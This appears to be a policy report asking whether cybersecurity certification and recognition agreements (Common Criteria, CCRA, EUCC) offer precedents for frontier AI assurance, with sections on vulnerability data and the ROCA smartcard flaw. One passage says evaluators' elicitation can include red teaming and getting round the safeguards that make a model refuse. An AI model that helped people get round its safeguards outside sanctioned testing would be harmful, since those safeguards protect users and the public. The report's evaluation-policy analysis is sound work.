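# What international cybersecurity agreements reveal about prospects for AI assurance regimes

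## The three kinds of cybersecurity cooperation and what AI assurance means

Governments cooperate on cybersecurity in three main ways. Some accept each other's security certificates for IT products, so that a vendor does not have to repeat an evaluation in every country. States have agreed at the United Nations on voluntary norms for their behaviour in cyberspace. The national teams that handle computer security incidents share warnings and technical help.

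A similar problem has now arisen with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Several governments have set up institutes to test these models, and the companies that build them sell the same model in many countries at once. An assurance regime is the set of rules, bodies and tests by which someone other than the developer gains justified confidence in a claim about a product. It is still an open question whether one country's assurance regime for frontier AI could serve another country, and the cybersecurity agreements are among the closest precedents. Whether those agreements made anyone more secure matters most, but it is much harder to establish than whether governments signed them.

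### Certification, accreditation and mutual recognition

Suppose a company makes an electric coffee maker and wants to sell it at home and abroad. A laboratory tests how hot the heating element gets and whether the casing can give a shock, and writes a report. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), written for the US standards agency NIST, sets out an international vocabulary in which testing produces information about a product but does not include a statement that the product passed. Somebody has to review the report and make that statement. If the manufacturer makes it, it is called a supplier's declaration. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body, independent of the manufacturer, that the product met stated requirements.

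Accreditation is a formal finding that a laboratory or certifying body is competent and impartial. It does not show that the coffee makers a laboratory tests are good. Certifying bodies also check one another through peer assessments, in which experts from other participating countries examine how a country's certifying body works.

Mutual recognition is an agreement to accept another country's test results or certificates without repeating the work. Electrical goods have had such a system for decades. IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* gives its ideal as "one product, one test, one mark, where applicable". Strictly, recognising a result means acknowledging that it is valid, while accepting it means using it, so a ministry can grant that a foreign laboratory did sound work and still insist on its own tests.

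None of this helps if the requirements cover the wrong thing. Carnahan and Phelps describe a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element. An accredited body could honestly certify a pot against that standard, and every country could recognize the certificate, but the pot could still catch fire.

### What certificates, norms and emergency teams are for

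A security certificate does for a firewall or a smart card roughly what a safety certificate does for a coffee maker. The main international standard is the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408). A vendor states what its product does to protect itself, a laboratory examines the product against those claims, and a national body certifies the result. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), participating governments accept each other's certificates. The participants list four objectives: to hold evaluations to a high and consistent standard that adds to confidence in the products, to improve the supply of evaluated products, to end duplicate evaluations, and to make the process more efficient. They do not list reducing security failures as an objective, though they presumably hoped for it.

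The UN cyber norms are eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour that UN experts agreed on in 2015. One is that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure. There is no process for testing or certifying that states comply, and no tribunal to rule on breaches. The norms are mainly useful in diplomacy, where a government that accuses another of an attack can point to a text both have endorsed.

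A computer emergency response team (CERT, though many are called CSIRTs) takes reports of intrusions and software flaws, helps victims contain the damage, and warns others who may be next. Attacks cross borders, so the teams need contacts abroad. For example, a team that traces an attack to a hijacked server in another country needs someone there who will respond and get the server switched off.

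Product certification most resembles AI evaluation, since both involve a laboratory, a product and a report. The norms and the CERTs are less direct comparisons. Much AI testing relies on voluntary promises, as the norms do, and it is valuable partly because it can help one government warn another in time, as the CERTs do.

### What a frontier AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The developer, a government institute or an outside evaluator may run it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and from an audit, which systematically examines a company's records, technology and claims to give others assurance about them. Most of what government institutes have done so far is evaluation.

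The best-known of them, Britain's AI Security Institute, dates from November 2023. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute wrote before it changed its name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025, describes four methods:

- automated question sets, which a language model grades against marking schemes that experts wrote;
- agent tests, in which the model gets software tools and has to carry out a long task, such as finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system;
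- expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand;
- human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

The institute planned to start with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including the report, and to add expert work, which can take several more weeks, only if the tests revealed something surprising.

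A low score on any of these may mean that the model can't do the task, or that the evaluator didn't try hard enough to get it to. That effort is called elicitation, and it covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and other work an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. It can include extra training on the task, or getting round the safeguards that make a model refuse. The AI Security Institute admitted at the time that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling of a model's abilities. The comparison with the coffee maker fails here, because two competent laboratories that heat the same element should read about the same temperature, whereas two competent institutes can report quite different scores for the same model, without either making a mistake, if one gave it better tools. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading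 within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it.

Government evaluators mostly test models that developers choose to give them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It cites a Politico report from September 2026 that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. The American tests are also voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had finalised a framework for them.

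These evaluations are not certificates. In its early account, the institute considered the science "too nascent" to certify a system as safe. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) left the certification of AI products out of its scope. It considered accrediting the firms that assess AI and certifying the processes they use, but concluded that the market was not yet mature enough for either. One worry was that certifying a process might imply a consensus among experts that does not exist. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) is more hopeful, and treats the existing international accreditation networks as the infrastructure for mutual recognition, which now needs extending to AI. Both positions may be right, because a network for accrediting laboratories can be ready well before anyone knows what the laboratories should measure.

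### What one government could accept from another

Suppose an institute in one country gives a new model twenty hacking tasks and the model completes fourteen. The test result is that count plus a description of the tools and effort behind it. The institute then makes a judgement that the model would give real help to an inexperienced attacker. Finally, a regulator or the developer allows the release if certain safeguards are in place. A second government could accept the count and reject the judgement, or accept both and still refuse the release.

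What governments accept from each other varies by field, but, as with Common Criteria, each government keeps the final decision. In chemicals, governments accept each other's test results. Under the Mutual Acceptance of Data system, a safety test that follows common guidelines in one country counts in all 38 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and in seven others, according to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*. Each government still assesses the data for itself and sets its own level of protection. Medicines regulators go further and use each other's judgements. ICMRA's *Statement from Global Medicines Regulators on the Value of Regulatory Reliance* adopts the World Health Organization's definition, under which a regulator may give "significant weight to assessments performed by another authority" but remains responsible for its own decision. A Common Criteria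 certificate is also a judgement that a product met its requirements, and a government that recognises it can still choose not to buy the product.

An AI test result can fall well short of a judgement about risk. The AI Security Institute recently found that two leading open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Another government could readily adopt those measurements, but how worried it should be depends on how well its own hospitals and banks are defended, which the institute knows very little about.

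A government can rely on a foreign institute's evaluation and still check it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes outside assessments that check how the developer did its work from those that test the same safety claims with independent methods. A government could check the institute's evaluation in either way. Reviewing the institute's work usually takes fewer resources, but it is less likely to expose a flaw in the method.

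### Security gains and the problem of comparison

A security gain means fewer or less harmful security failures than would have occurred without the agreement. People often count outputs, such as certificates issued, meetings held and contacts listed, because they are far easier to count than this outcome. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes an index of countries' capacity for cross-border cooperation on AI. Two of its indicators are whether the national accreditation body has signed an international recognition arrangement and whether the country has signed a memorandum or joint statement involving AI with another country. "Capacity" is a fair term for what these indicators measure, but a country could meet both without having prevented any security failures.

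The definition also depends on a counterfactual, what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe directly. For the chemicals programme, the OECD compared the world as it is with one in which each country had developed its own test methods. It estimated from industry surveys that a second country would then have refused 30% of the test data on industrial chemicals and 35% of the data on new pesticides and biocides, so companies would have had to repeat the tests. A full set of tests on one new pesticide ingredient costs about €21.5 million. On this reckoning, the programme saves about €309 million a year after its own costs. The estimate is careful, but its counterfactual relies on answers from the companies that save the money. It also covers only avoided testing and leaves out benefits to health and the environment, so it is good evidence that recognition saves money but does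 not show whether chemicals became safer.

Selection bias is harder to detect, and an invented example shows how large it can be. Two hundred companies each sell one model of home router. Half the companies are careful, and their routers average two serious flaws a year; the other half are careless, and theirs average ten. A government introduces a security certificate that changes nothing about any router. Eighty of the careful companies obtain it, since they already had most of the paperwork, and so do ten of the careless ones. The ninety certified routers now average 2.9 flaws and the other 110 average 8.5. The minister can truthfully announce that certified routers have about a third as many flaws as the rest, although the certificate had no effect on security. Comparing only the careful companies would reveal this, because their certified and uncertified routers both average two flaws,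 but an outsider usually cannot tell which companies are careful.

The bias can also run the other way. If vendors mostly seek certificates for products that attackers care about, researchers will examine those products more closely and find more flaws. Results from voluntary AI testing could be misread in a similar way, because the developers who agree to it may well be the more cautious ones. Brundage and colleagues raise a related concern that selective participation would put the burden on responsible developers and leave the public exposed to the least responsible ones.

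### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on the cybersecurity agreements varies widely in quality. Treaty texts and official rules show what governments promised, and often what they deliberately avoided promising, but not whether anyone kept those promises. Product records, chiefly public databases of vulnerabilities, are more direct evidence of outcomes, but they contain only the flaws that somebody found and reported, so a product with few entries may be secure or may not have been examined.

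People who have worked inside laboratories and certifying bodies know things that no database records, such as how much time an examiner actually spent on the source code. But there are few of them, and those who speak up may have a grievance or a business to promote. Records of state conduct, such as public accusations and sanctions, show breaches much better than restraint, because an attack that a government decided against leaves no trace.

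Comparing outcomes before and after an agreement requires measuring them the same way in both periods. Even then, other things change at the same time. If detected attacks fall after two states sign a pledge, for example, the attackers may have stopped, or they may have become harder to detect. It helps to have a comparison group that the agreement did not affect.

Controlled experiments deal with the router problem best. If researchers randomly choose which network operators receive a warning about a flaw, the warned and unwarned groups will have about the same mix of careful and careless operators, and the warning probably caused any later difference between them. Researchers can't randomly assign treaties to states, so experiments can test a particular thing that a CERT does, such as sending warnings, but can hardly test the effect of a norm or a recognition agreement as a whole.

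## How a Common Criteria certificate is recognised abroad

The Common Criteria grew out of two older sets of rules. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. It graded whole computer systems on a single scale from D to A1, and each grade set both the security features a system needed and how thoroughly evaluators had to examine them. In the early 1990s France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom merged their national criteria into the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which let vendors choose which security features to claim and graded only how thoroughly those features had been examined. A vendor selling on both sides of the Atlantic could need both evaluations, so the US and the four European governments joined with Canada to write the Common Criteria, which became an ISO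 standard in 1999. Like an ITSEC grade, a Common Criteria Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), on a scale from 1 to 7, measures how thoroughly a product was examined, not how much security it offers.

### One firewall, from claim to certificate

In August 2023 the Dutch certification scheme issued a certificate for FortiOS 7.0.7, the software that runs the American company Fortinet's firewalls. The official list, Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024), gives its level as EAL4+. The plus sign marks an extra requirement, here for how the vendor handles reported flaws. Patel, who evaluated network products at an accredited American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, describes the process of obtaining such a certificate in *SoK* (2026).

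The vendor starts by writing the Security Target, which defines the part of the product that the laboratory will examine and lists its security functions. For a firewall, the vendor might include the packet filter and the administrator's login but leave out the web filter, even if many customers bought the product for that feature. The vendor can also exclude a function by assuming that another system will perform it. For example, if the Security Target assumes that the customer's own company directory will check administrators' passwords, the laboratory does not test password checking.

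A Protection Profile takes away much of a vendor's freedom to choose its product's security requirements, because it lists the requirements for every product in a category. The American scheme has gone furthest, dropping EALs altogether and requiring a Security Target to contain exactly the requirements in the Protection Profile. Elsewhere, vendors can still choose between an EAL and a Protection Profile, and some use both. Canada certified FortiOS 6.2.7 at EAL4+ in October 2021 and then against a Protection Profile three months later.

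At the laboratory, an evaluator follows the vendor's manual to set up the firewall exactly as the Security Target describes, then tests it. To check that the firewall verifies the identity of the systems it connects to, for example, the evaluator gives it faulty digital credentials and watches the network traffic to see whether it refuses them for the right reason. The laboratory also looks for vulnerabilities, and the evaluation level determines how strong an attacker it must imitate. According to Patel, the whole process takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

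The laboratory records its findings in an Evaluation Technical Report and sends it to the national certifying body, which checks that the evaluators applied the method correctly and that the evidence supports their verdicts. If both conditions are met, the body issues the certificate and publishes the Security Target with a shorter Certification Report. The technical report stays confidential. The certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration, so it does not apply after a software update or after a customer switches on a feature that was off during the evaluation.

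The vendor doesn't have to do anything more for the certificate to be accepted abroad. The certificate stays on the international list for five years and then moves to an archive unless the vendor gets it extended. The foreign government sees the verdict and a summary of the reasons, but not the test records, because the laboratory can disclose a vendor's commercial secrets only with the vendor's written agreement. Governments in the chemicals programme do get the test data.

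### What the participating governments agreed to

A government that can't see the evidence has to trust the body that did, and much of the recognition arrangement, the CCRA, is about how to justify that trust. The current text dates from 2014 and replaced the Common Criteria (2000) arrangement. The articles that matter most here have the same numbers and much the same content in both.

Under Article 9, every existing participant must consent before a new country joins, and again before a country's certifying body starts to issue certificates that others recognise. The body must first undergo a "shadow certification", in which experts from other participating countries watch it take a real product through the process. Article 6 then provides for a fresh assessment of each body, described as voluntary, at least every five years. Certificates are also normally valid for five years, so a body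 whose standards slipped soon after one assessment could issue certificates that were still valid after the next. The articles do not show how strict these checks have been, or whether certified firewalls are harder to break into.

Article 3 allows wide exceptions. A government can refuse a certificate when accepting it would conflict with national, international or European law. It can also refuse one for any system that handles classified information, though only for that use. According to the 2000 preamble, governments would make separate agreements for their most sensitive systems. Recognition is therefore weakest where a failure would harm a government most. That seems a reasonable choice, but it limits what the arrangement can show about trust between states.

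Under Article 11, governments that disagree about a certificate are supposed to discuss it first, and then take the matter to a management committee on which every participant sits. The committee documents its findings but can't impose a solution. A government that remains unconvinced may stop recognising the certificates in question and notify the committee. In Article 18, the participants agree that the arrangement does not bind them in law and that they will not try to enforce it in any court. A certificate is also not a warranty from the government that issued it or from any government that recognises it.

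Participants' freedom to ignore the arrangement in a hard case makes it look weak, but may also be why it exists at all. The founding participants in 2000 included the US National Security Agency and the signals intelligence agencies of Australia, Canada and Britain. Such agencies were unlikely to sign an arrangement that bound them to a foreign laboratory's opinion.

The two texts differ on who may certify. In 2000 the participants accepted that both governmental and non-governmental bodies could do trustworthy work, but the 2014 text excludes purely commercial ones. The most likely reason is that recognition commits governments, whereas a company that depends on certification fees gains from each lenient certificate and leaves the risk to buyers in other countries. A private company can still operate a scheme. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists one, TrustCB, as the operator of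 the Dutch scheme. But only a participant can authorise a certificate for recognition, and only government bodies can be participants, so a government still backs every recognised certificate.

### Why the ceiling fell from EAL 4 to EAL 2

The 2000 arrangement covered certificates up to EAL 4. Since 2014, Article 2 has limited recognition to EAL 2 unless the product meets a collaborative Protection Profile, in which case the limit is still EAL 4. In both cases governments also recognise the extra requirement for handling reported flaws. If a certificate exceeds the limit, other members recognise it only up to that limit. FortiOS 7.0.7 therefore counts as EAL4+ in the Netherlands but only as EAL 2 in other CCRA countries, unless its Security Target also claims a collaborative profile. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a notice from Germany's information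 security agency (BSI), shows that governments phased the change in slowly. Certificates from before 8 September 2014 kept their old recognition, and evaluations already under way could use the old rules until September 2017.

The change was meant to make results comparable and reproducible. Results are comparable if a buyer can know that two certified firewalls met the same requirements in the same tests. They are reproducible if a second laboratory would reach the same verdict on the same firewall. EAL 4 evaluations against a vendor's own Security Target did badly on both counts. Two firewalls could each hold an EAL 4 certificate for quite different claims. EAL 4 is also the lowest level at which the standard requires evaluators to see source code, and what they find depends on their skill and how long they spend reading it. The participants had conceded as early as 2000 that no criteria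 could cover every case and that evaluators would often need "expert professional judgement".

Two laboratories have less to disagree about in an EAL 2 evaluation than in a deeper one. A collaborative Protection Profile also reduces disagreement, by specifying in advance which tests go with which requirement. Accompanying documents explain how to apply the general standard to a type of product, such as a firewall or an encrypted disk. Governments were therefore willing to recognise deeper evaluations if they used a collaborative profile.

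This arrangement has two drawbacks. First, a vendor who commissions a deeper evaluation without such a profile now pays for scrutiny that counts only at home or under some other agreement. Second, the profiles take a long time to write. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, the group working on dedicated security components, the parts of a device that guard its keys and other secrets, released its first document for public comment in December 2016 and published version 1.0 of the profile in September 2020. Until a group has covered a type of product, other countries recognise its evaluation only up to EAL 2, however good the laboratory was.

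### Who issues certificates and who only accepts them

Some CCRA members run a certification scheme and issue certificates that the other members recognise, while the rest only accept certificates issued by others. The Common Criteria membership list in January 2026 had eighteen countries in each group.

The countries that issued certificates were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey and the United States. Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ethiopia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Indonesia, Israel, Jordan, New Zealand, Pakistan, Slovakia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom accepted certificates but did not issue them.

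Membership has grown from 30 to 36 since January 2019, but the number of members that issue certificates is the same. Poland and Qatar began issuing in 2023, after the United Kingdom and New Zealand had stopped. When the United Kingdom stopped in October 2019, its National Cyber Security Centre explained that security depends on sound design, awareness of threats and quick responses, that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant, and that few British buyers or developers wanted certification. It said running a scheme was "no longer an appropriate use of its resources". New Zealand, which had shared a scheme with Australia, stepped back in October 2021 because its role as an issuer no longer matched the effort it was putting in.

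Britain's decision to stop issuing certificates is better evidence of the value of certification than anything in the treaty text, because a founding member decided that the work was not worth its cost. But the evidence is ambiguous, because recognition means a country loses little by stopping. Britain still accepts certificates from eighteen other countries and still helps to write collaborative Protection Profiles. A vendor that wants to sell to a British ministry can get its certificate in Spain, so weak demand for British certificates is roughly what one would expect if the arrangement were working.

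China and Russia do not appear in the BSI list of countries that had signed the new arrangement by September 2014, and neither had joined by January 2026. Their companies still get products certified in member countries. The 2024 product list includes a firewall from the Chinese company Hillstone and a database from Huawei, both with Dutch certificates, and a web firewall from the Russian company Positive Technologies with a Spanish one. Recognition depends on which country issued the certificate, not on where the product was made. A state can therefore stay outside the arrangement while its vendors get most of the commercial benefit, and members get some scrutiny of those vendors' products without having to trust a Chinese or Russian certifying body.

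### Europe's deeper tier

Some European governments recognised each other's certificates before the CCRA existed, under an agreement named after the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security (SOG-IS). BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* dates the first version to March 1998, when eleven countries began to accept each other's ITSEC certificates. SOG-IS (1999) added the Common Criteria, and SOG-IS (2010) has an annex on "technical domains", which are families of products with an agreed evaluation method. Smart cards are the main example. A smaller group of countries whose laboratories used shared methods could accept deeper evaluations from one another than CCRA members would.

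The European Union has since turned that agreement into law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up a scheme called the EUCC, based on the SOG-IS agreement and its procedures. It has applied since 27 February 2025, when national schemes for the same products lost their effect. Certifications already in progress under those schemes had another year to finish.

The EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", based on how determined an attacker the laboratory must imitate, on a scale from 1 to 5. "Substantial" covers 1 and 2, and "high" covers 3 to 5. An EAL 2 evaluation includes level 2 on this scale, so CCRA recognition without a collaborative profile ends about where "high" begins. For levels 4 and 5, the product must normally belong to a technical domain or meet one of a short list of Protection Profiles.

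Any body that issues certificates at the "high" level must undergo peer assessment at least every five years. The assessors normally come in person. When the assessment covers a technical domain, they also visit the laboratories and question the evaluators about particular methods of attack. Their report grades each fault by severity. A committee of national authorities, the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, can set a deadline for fixing the faults and, if the body misses it, may publish a negative opinion along with the report. Outsiders therefore have a chance to learn that a certifying body has failed, which the CCRA articles do not give them.

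Each national authority must also check the products behind at least 4% of certificates a year, chosen by risk. An authority that did only the minimum would cover about a fifth of its certificates in five years, and the rest would expire without such a check.

The EUCC differs most from the CCRA in how it handles flaws found after certification. The vendor must maintain a public channel for reports, record each potential vulnerability and assess whether an attacker of the strength assumed in the certificate could exploit it. If the flaw probably undermines the certificate, the vendor must report its analysis without undue delay and then propose a remedy, and the certifying body reviews the certificate. If an exploitable flaw can't be fixed, the body must withdraw the certificate. National authorities share information about the flaw, but not how to exploit it, with each other and with ENISA,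 the EU's cybersecurity agency, so that they can check whether it affects other certified products. None of the CCRA articles described above places such duties on vendors. The weak point is that the vendor makes the first assessment of its own flaw, although the certifying body can ask for the supporting information.

Anything a vendor sells as certified must be strictly identical to what the laboratory examined, which makes it harder to repair a certified product. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the scheme, treats removing an exploitable vulnerability as a major change that should lead to re-evaluation, while changes such as editorial ones need only maintenance. A vendor that quickly fixes a serious vulnerability therefore has to return to the laboratory to keep the certificate. The amendment also requires ENISA to publish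 the Security Target for every certificate, so buyers can see what the laboratory examined.

The EUCC rules set much stricter conditions for countries outside the EU than the CCRA does. A country that wants the certificates it issues under these rules to be recognised in Europe must conclude a mutual recognition agreement with the EU as a whole. It needs an independent public authority that can investigate and penalise, an independent accreditation body, a working procedure for handling vulnerabilities, and a way for people to complain and obtain a legal remedy. For the "high" level, it must also take part in an equivalent of European peer assessment.

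It is less clear how the two systems fit together. Seven of the CCRA's eighteen issuing countries are EU members, and their certifying bodies now have to use the EUCC for the products it covers. Yet the articles of the regulation mention the CCRA only as the publisher of the standard, and contain no rule on whether an EUCC certificate counts as a CCRA certificate in countries such as Japan or the United States. In its comments on the draft, the industry association Eurosmart (2023) called recognition outside the EU "a significant uncertainty" for many of those affected and asked member states to uphold the CCRA rules until the EU had an equivalent agreement. It also pointed out that the draft had no provision for accepting Protection Profiles recognised outside the EU.

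## What vulnerability records show about certified products

Researchers have used public lists of vulnerabilities to study how certified products fared after evaluation. A reported flaw can receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which serves as a shared identifier. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, adds the vendor, product and versions affected, the kind of programming mistake behind the flaw, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

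The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) does not list certificates, and product names on certificates often differ from those in the NVD. Researchers therefore have to match certificates to NVD entries, and their results depend heavily on how well they do it.

### Matching flaws to certificates

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that did this for every certificate on the official Common Criteria site, 1,631 active and 3,725 archived. The program accepts a match only if the vendor is the same, the first two parts of the version number agree and the product names are similar enough. For FortiOS 7.0.7, it would look for a Fortinet product with a name close to "FortiOS" and a version number beginning with 7.0. It then assigns the certificate every flaw the NVD lists for that product.

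Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of them correct. This figure is the program's precision and does not measure how many matches the program missed. The program found a product record for only 684 certificates, or 13%. The results could not show any flaws in the products covered by the other 87%, even if those products had them.

The program found at least one vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates (5%) and 274 of the archived ones (7%). These percentages don't show that the other certified products had no known flaws, because all 362 certificates were among the 684 with a product record in the NVD. Just over half of those 684 had at least one vulnerability, but that share probably overstates how common known flaws are among certified products, because a product often enters the NVD's list only when someone reports a flaw in it.

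About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product received its certificate, so the evaluators could not have looked them up. The other 41% were already public, but the laboratories may not have missed all of them. The program ignores the third part of a version number, so it can count a flaw in version 5.1 against version 5.1.2, even if the vendor released 5.1.2 to fix it.

Certified products can also keep known flaws for a long time. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates, the documents that cover minor changes to a certified product, for products in which a flaw had been found. In one, the vendor fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was certified. In another, the vendor left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual to ensure customers kept it switched off. Several vendors argued that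 a flaw lay outside the part of the product the laboratory had evaluated, and gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

### Assurance levels and severity

If deeper evaluation removes flaws before a product goes on sale, products with a higher EAL should have fewer or milder flaws afterwards. The researchers tested this with a rank correlation, which compares the order of products by EAL with their order by number or severity of flaws. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (unrelated orders) to 1 (identical orders).

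The correlation between EAL and the number of flaws was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between EAL and the average severity of a product's flaws was −0.28, which means that differences in EAL account for about 8% of the variation in the severity ranks. If you picked two of these products with different EALs at random, the one with the higher EAL would have the milder flaws roughly six times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance.

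The authors also tested individual requirements, such as how thoroughly the laboratory looks for vulnerabilities. For six of the nine, they found correlations with severity between −0.24 and −0.35 and called the relationship "strong". That word is too strong, since even −0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in severity. Their claim that the pattern is unlikely to be chance is better supported. For EAL, a correlation this large would arise by chance about once in 24,000 times if there were no real relationship.

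The severity sample is also smaller than it looks, because average severity exists only for products with at least one recorded flaw. The reported odds are consistent with a sample of roughly 190 certificates. If deep evaluation had removed every flaw from some products, the severity figures would exclude those products. The improvement would show up instead in the number of flaws, but EAL made almost no difference to that number.

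For one requirement, the correlation was positive, at 0.06. Products whose vendors had met stricter conditions on handling reported flaws had slightly more recorded flaws. The paper reports no positive associations, but it tested only for negative ones. Its figures imply that a positive correlation of this size would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. It is more likely that these vendors publish flaws that others fix quietly or never hear about than that better handling of flaws makes products less secure. If so, NVD counts partly measure how open a vendor is.

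### Why the records cannot show a security gain

The study has no comparison group of uncertified products. The closest it comes is a comparison with open-source software, whose eight most common kinds of mistake were all among the fifteen most common in certified products. The most common kind in certified products was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. But the comparison covers only the mix of mistakes, which would stay the same even if certification halved the number of every kind.

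The records have a larger gap for smartcards. Smartcards make up about a third of all certificates and 72% of active ones at EAL4 or above, but the program found only two distinct vulnerabilities in them, affecting 23 certificates. The researchers concluded that the smartcard industry does not use CVE as its main channel for reporting flaws, and left smartcards out of the rest of the analysis. The correlation between EAL and severity therefore omits most of the products that had the deepest evaluations.

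*Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (Švenda, 2025) lists publicly reported flaws in cryptographic hardware since 1996. Academics and small independent laboratories found most of them, usually without access to the design. Vendors and evaluation laboratories know the products much better but rarely appear on the list. Švenda, who also worked on *sec-certs*, thinks they have probably found many problems they never disclosed. If they found and fixed those problems before certification, then certification worked as intended, but the NVD has no record of it.

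The program also counts a flaw anywhere in a product, even if the laboratory never examined that part. The paper gives the example of a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to its local network. A flaw in the camera's network connection would still count against the certificate. The paper defends this method on the grounds that buyers expect the whole product to be secure. Counting every flaw is fair to buyers, but it makes the figures a poor test of the laboratories' work.

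The study therefore can't show whether certification made products more secure. Vendors who pay for a higher EAL may already have written careful code, as with the routers in the invented example earlier. They may also sell different kinds of product, with different typical flaws. A better test would compare certified products with uncertified ones of the same kind and age that researchers had examined equally closely. Nobody appears to have done this on a large scale, and Patel still cited *sec-certs* in October 2026 as the example of measuring flaws across the whole body of certificates.

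An earlier study suggests how much automatic matching misses. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* (2014), Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier searched the NVD by hand for databases and operating systems with EAL4+ certificates. They found known flaws in 25% of databases whose vendors used the formal maintenance process, 85% of other databases, and 22% of operating systems under maintenance. These rates are far higher than the 5% and 7% that the program found, probably because many people examine widely used products such as databases and operating systems.

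The gap between 25% and 85% may not be due to maintenance. A chart in the same paper shows only thirteen databases at about this level, so one or two products could change either percentage a lot. Maintenance also covers only minor changes, so a product with a serious flaw may drop out of the process. Kaluvuri and colleagues do not claim that the flaws were in the certified configurations.

### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

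One of the two smartcard flaws the program found was ROCA ("Return of Coppersmith's Attack"), which researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic discovered. It affected chips made by the German company Infineon, including some in products with EAL5+ certificates.

The flaw was in how the chips made keys for RSA, a common method of signing and encrypting. An RSA key starts with two large prime numbers, p and q. The owner publishes their product, N, and keeps the primes secret. Anyone who can work out p and q from N can sign documents as the owner. If the primes are random, working them out is practically impossible.

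Infineon's software library did not choose its primes at random. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found that every prime had the form

p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is a fixed number, the product of the first few dozen or more primes, and only k and a vary from key to key. The designers probably did this to make key generation faster on a small chip. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k has only 37 bits and a has 62, so the chip was really choosing among 2⁹⁹ primes rather than some 2²⁵⁶ candidates.

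An attacker who guesses a knows the remainder when p is divided by M. Don Coppersmith's method can recover a whole prime once about half of its information is known. M was much larger than this method needs, so the researchers replaced it with a smaller divisor of M, which left far fewer values of a to try. Breaking a 2048-bit key, the length Estonia used, would have cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing in 2017, and half that on average. The formula also left a recognizable pattern in N, so anyone could check in microseconds whether a key was vulnerable without breaking it.

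The researchers had no access to the library's code, so they worked out the formula from the keys the cards produced. According to Nemec and colleagues, even the certifiers received the library only in compiled form, without its source code.

Estonia depended on the flawed chips more than any other country. About 800,000 of its identity cards contained them, and citizens used the cards to log in to and sign documents for nearly 5,000 public and private services. The researchers looked up the public keys of about 130,000 randomly chosen citizens and found that 55% of the keys were vulnerable.

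The researchers told Infineon about the weakness in February 2017. On 20 June, an incident report from an affected Austrian provider went to all EU members under the EU's rules on electronic identification. It named two card products and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library that affected RSA keys. But it named the company that had built the card platform as the vendor, not Infineon, and neither product was the Estonian card.

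Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the Estonian card from this report. The certificates of the two named products refer to certificates for an Infineon chip, and more than a hundred other certificates refer to that chip. The Estonian card's certificate is not among them, because the card used a different Infineon chip with the same library. To find it, an official would have had to realise that the products shared a library and then search for every chip that contained it. The program could run that search quickly, but only after an expert had thought of it.

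Estonian officials did not make the connection. Valtna-Dvořák (2020), in *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification*, interviewed 41 Estonian experts who had worked on the case. They recalled that the Austrian notice had seemed too general to be relevant, and that Infineon's representative in Estonia had denied in June that the Austrian fault was related to Estonia's chips. The experts had an interest in how the case was judged, and part of the story is disputed. ERR News' *Ratas* reports that a representative of Gemalto, which made the cards, said he had warned two Estonian authorities on 15 June, and that the prime minister denied this.

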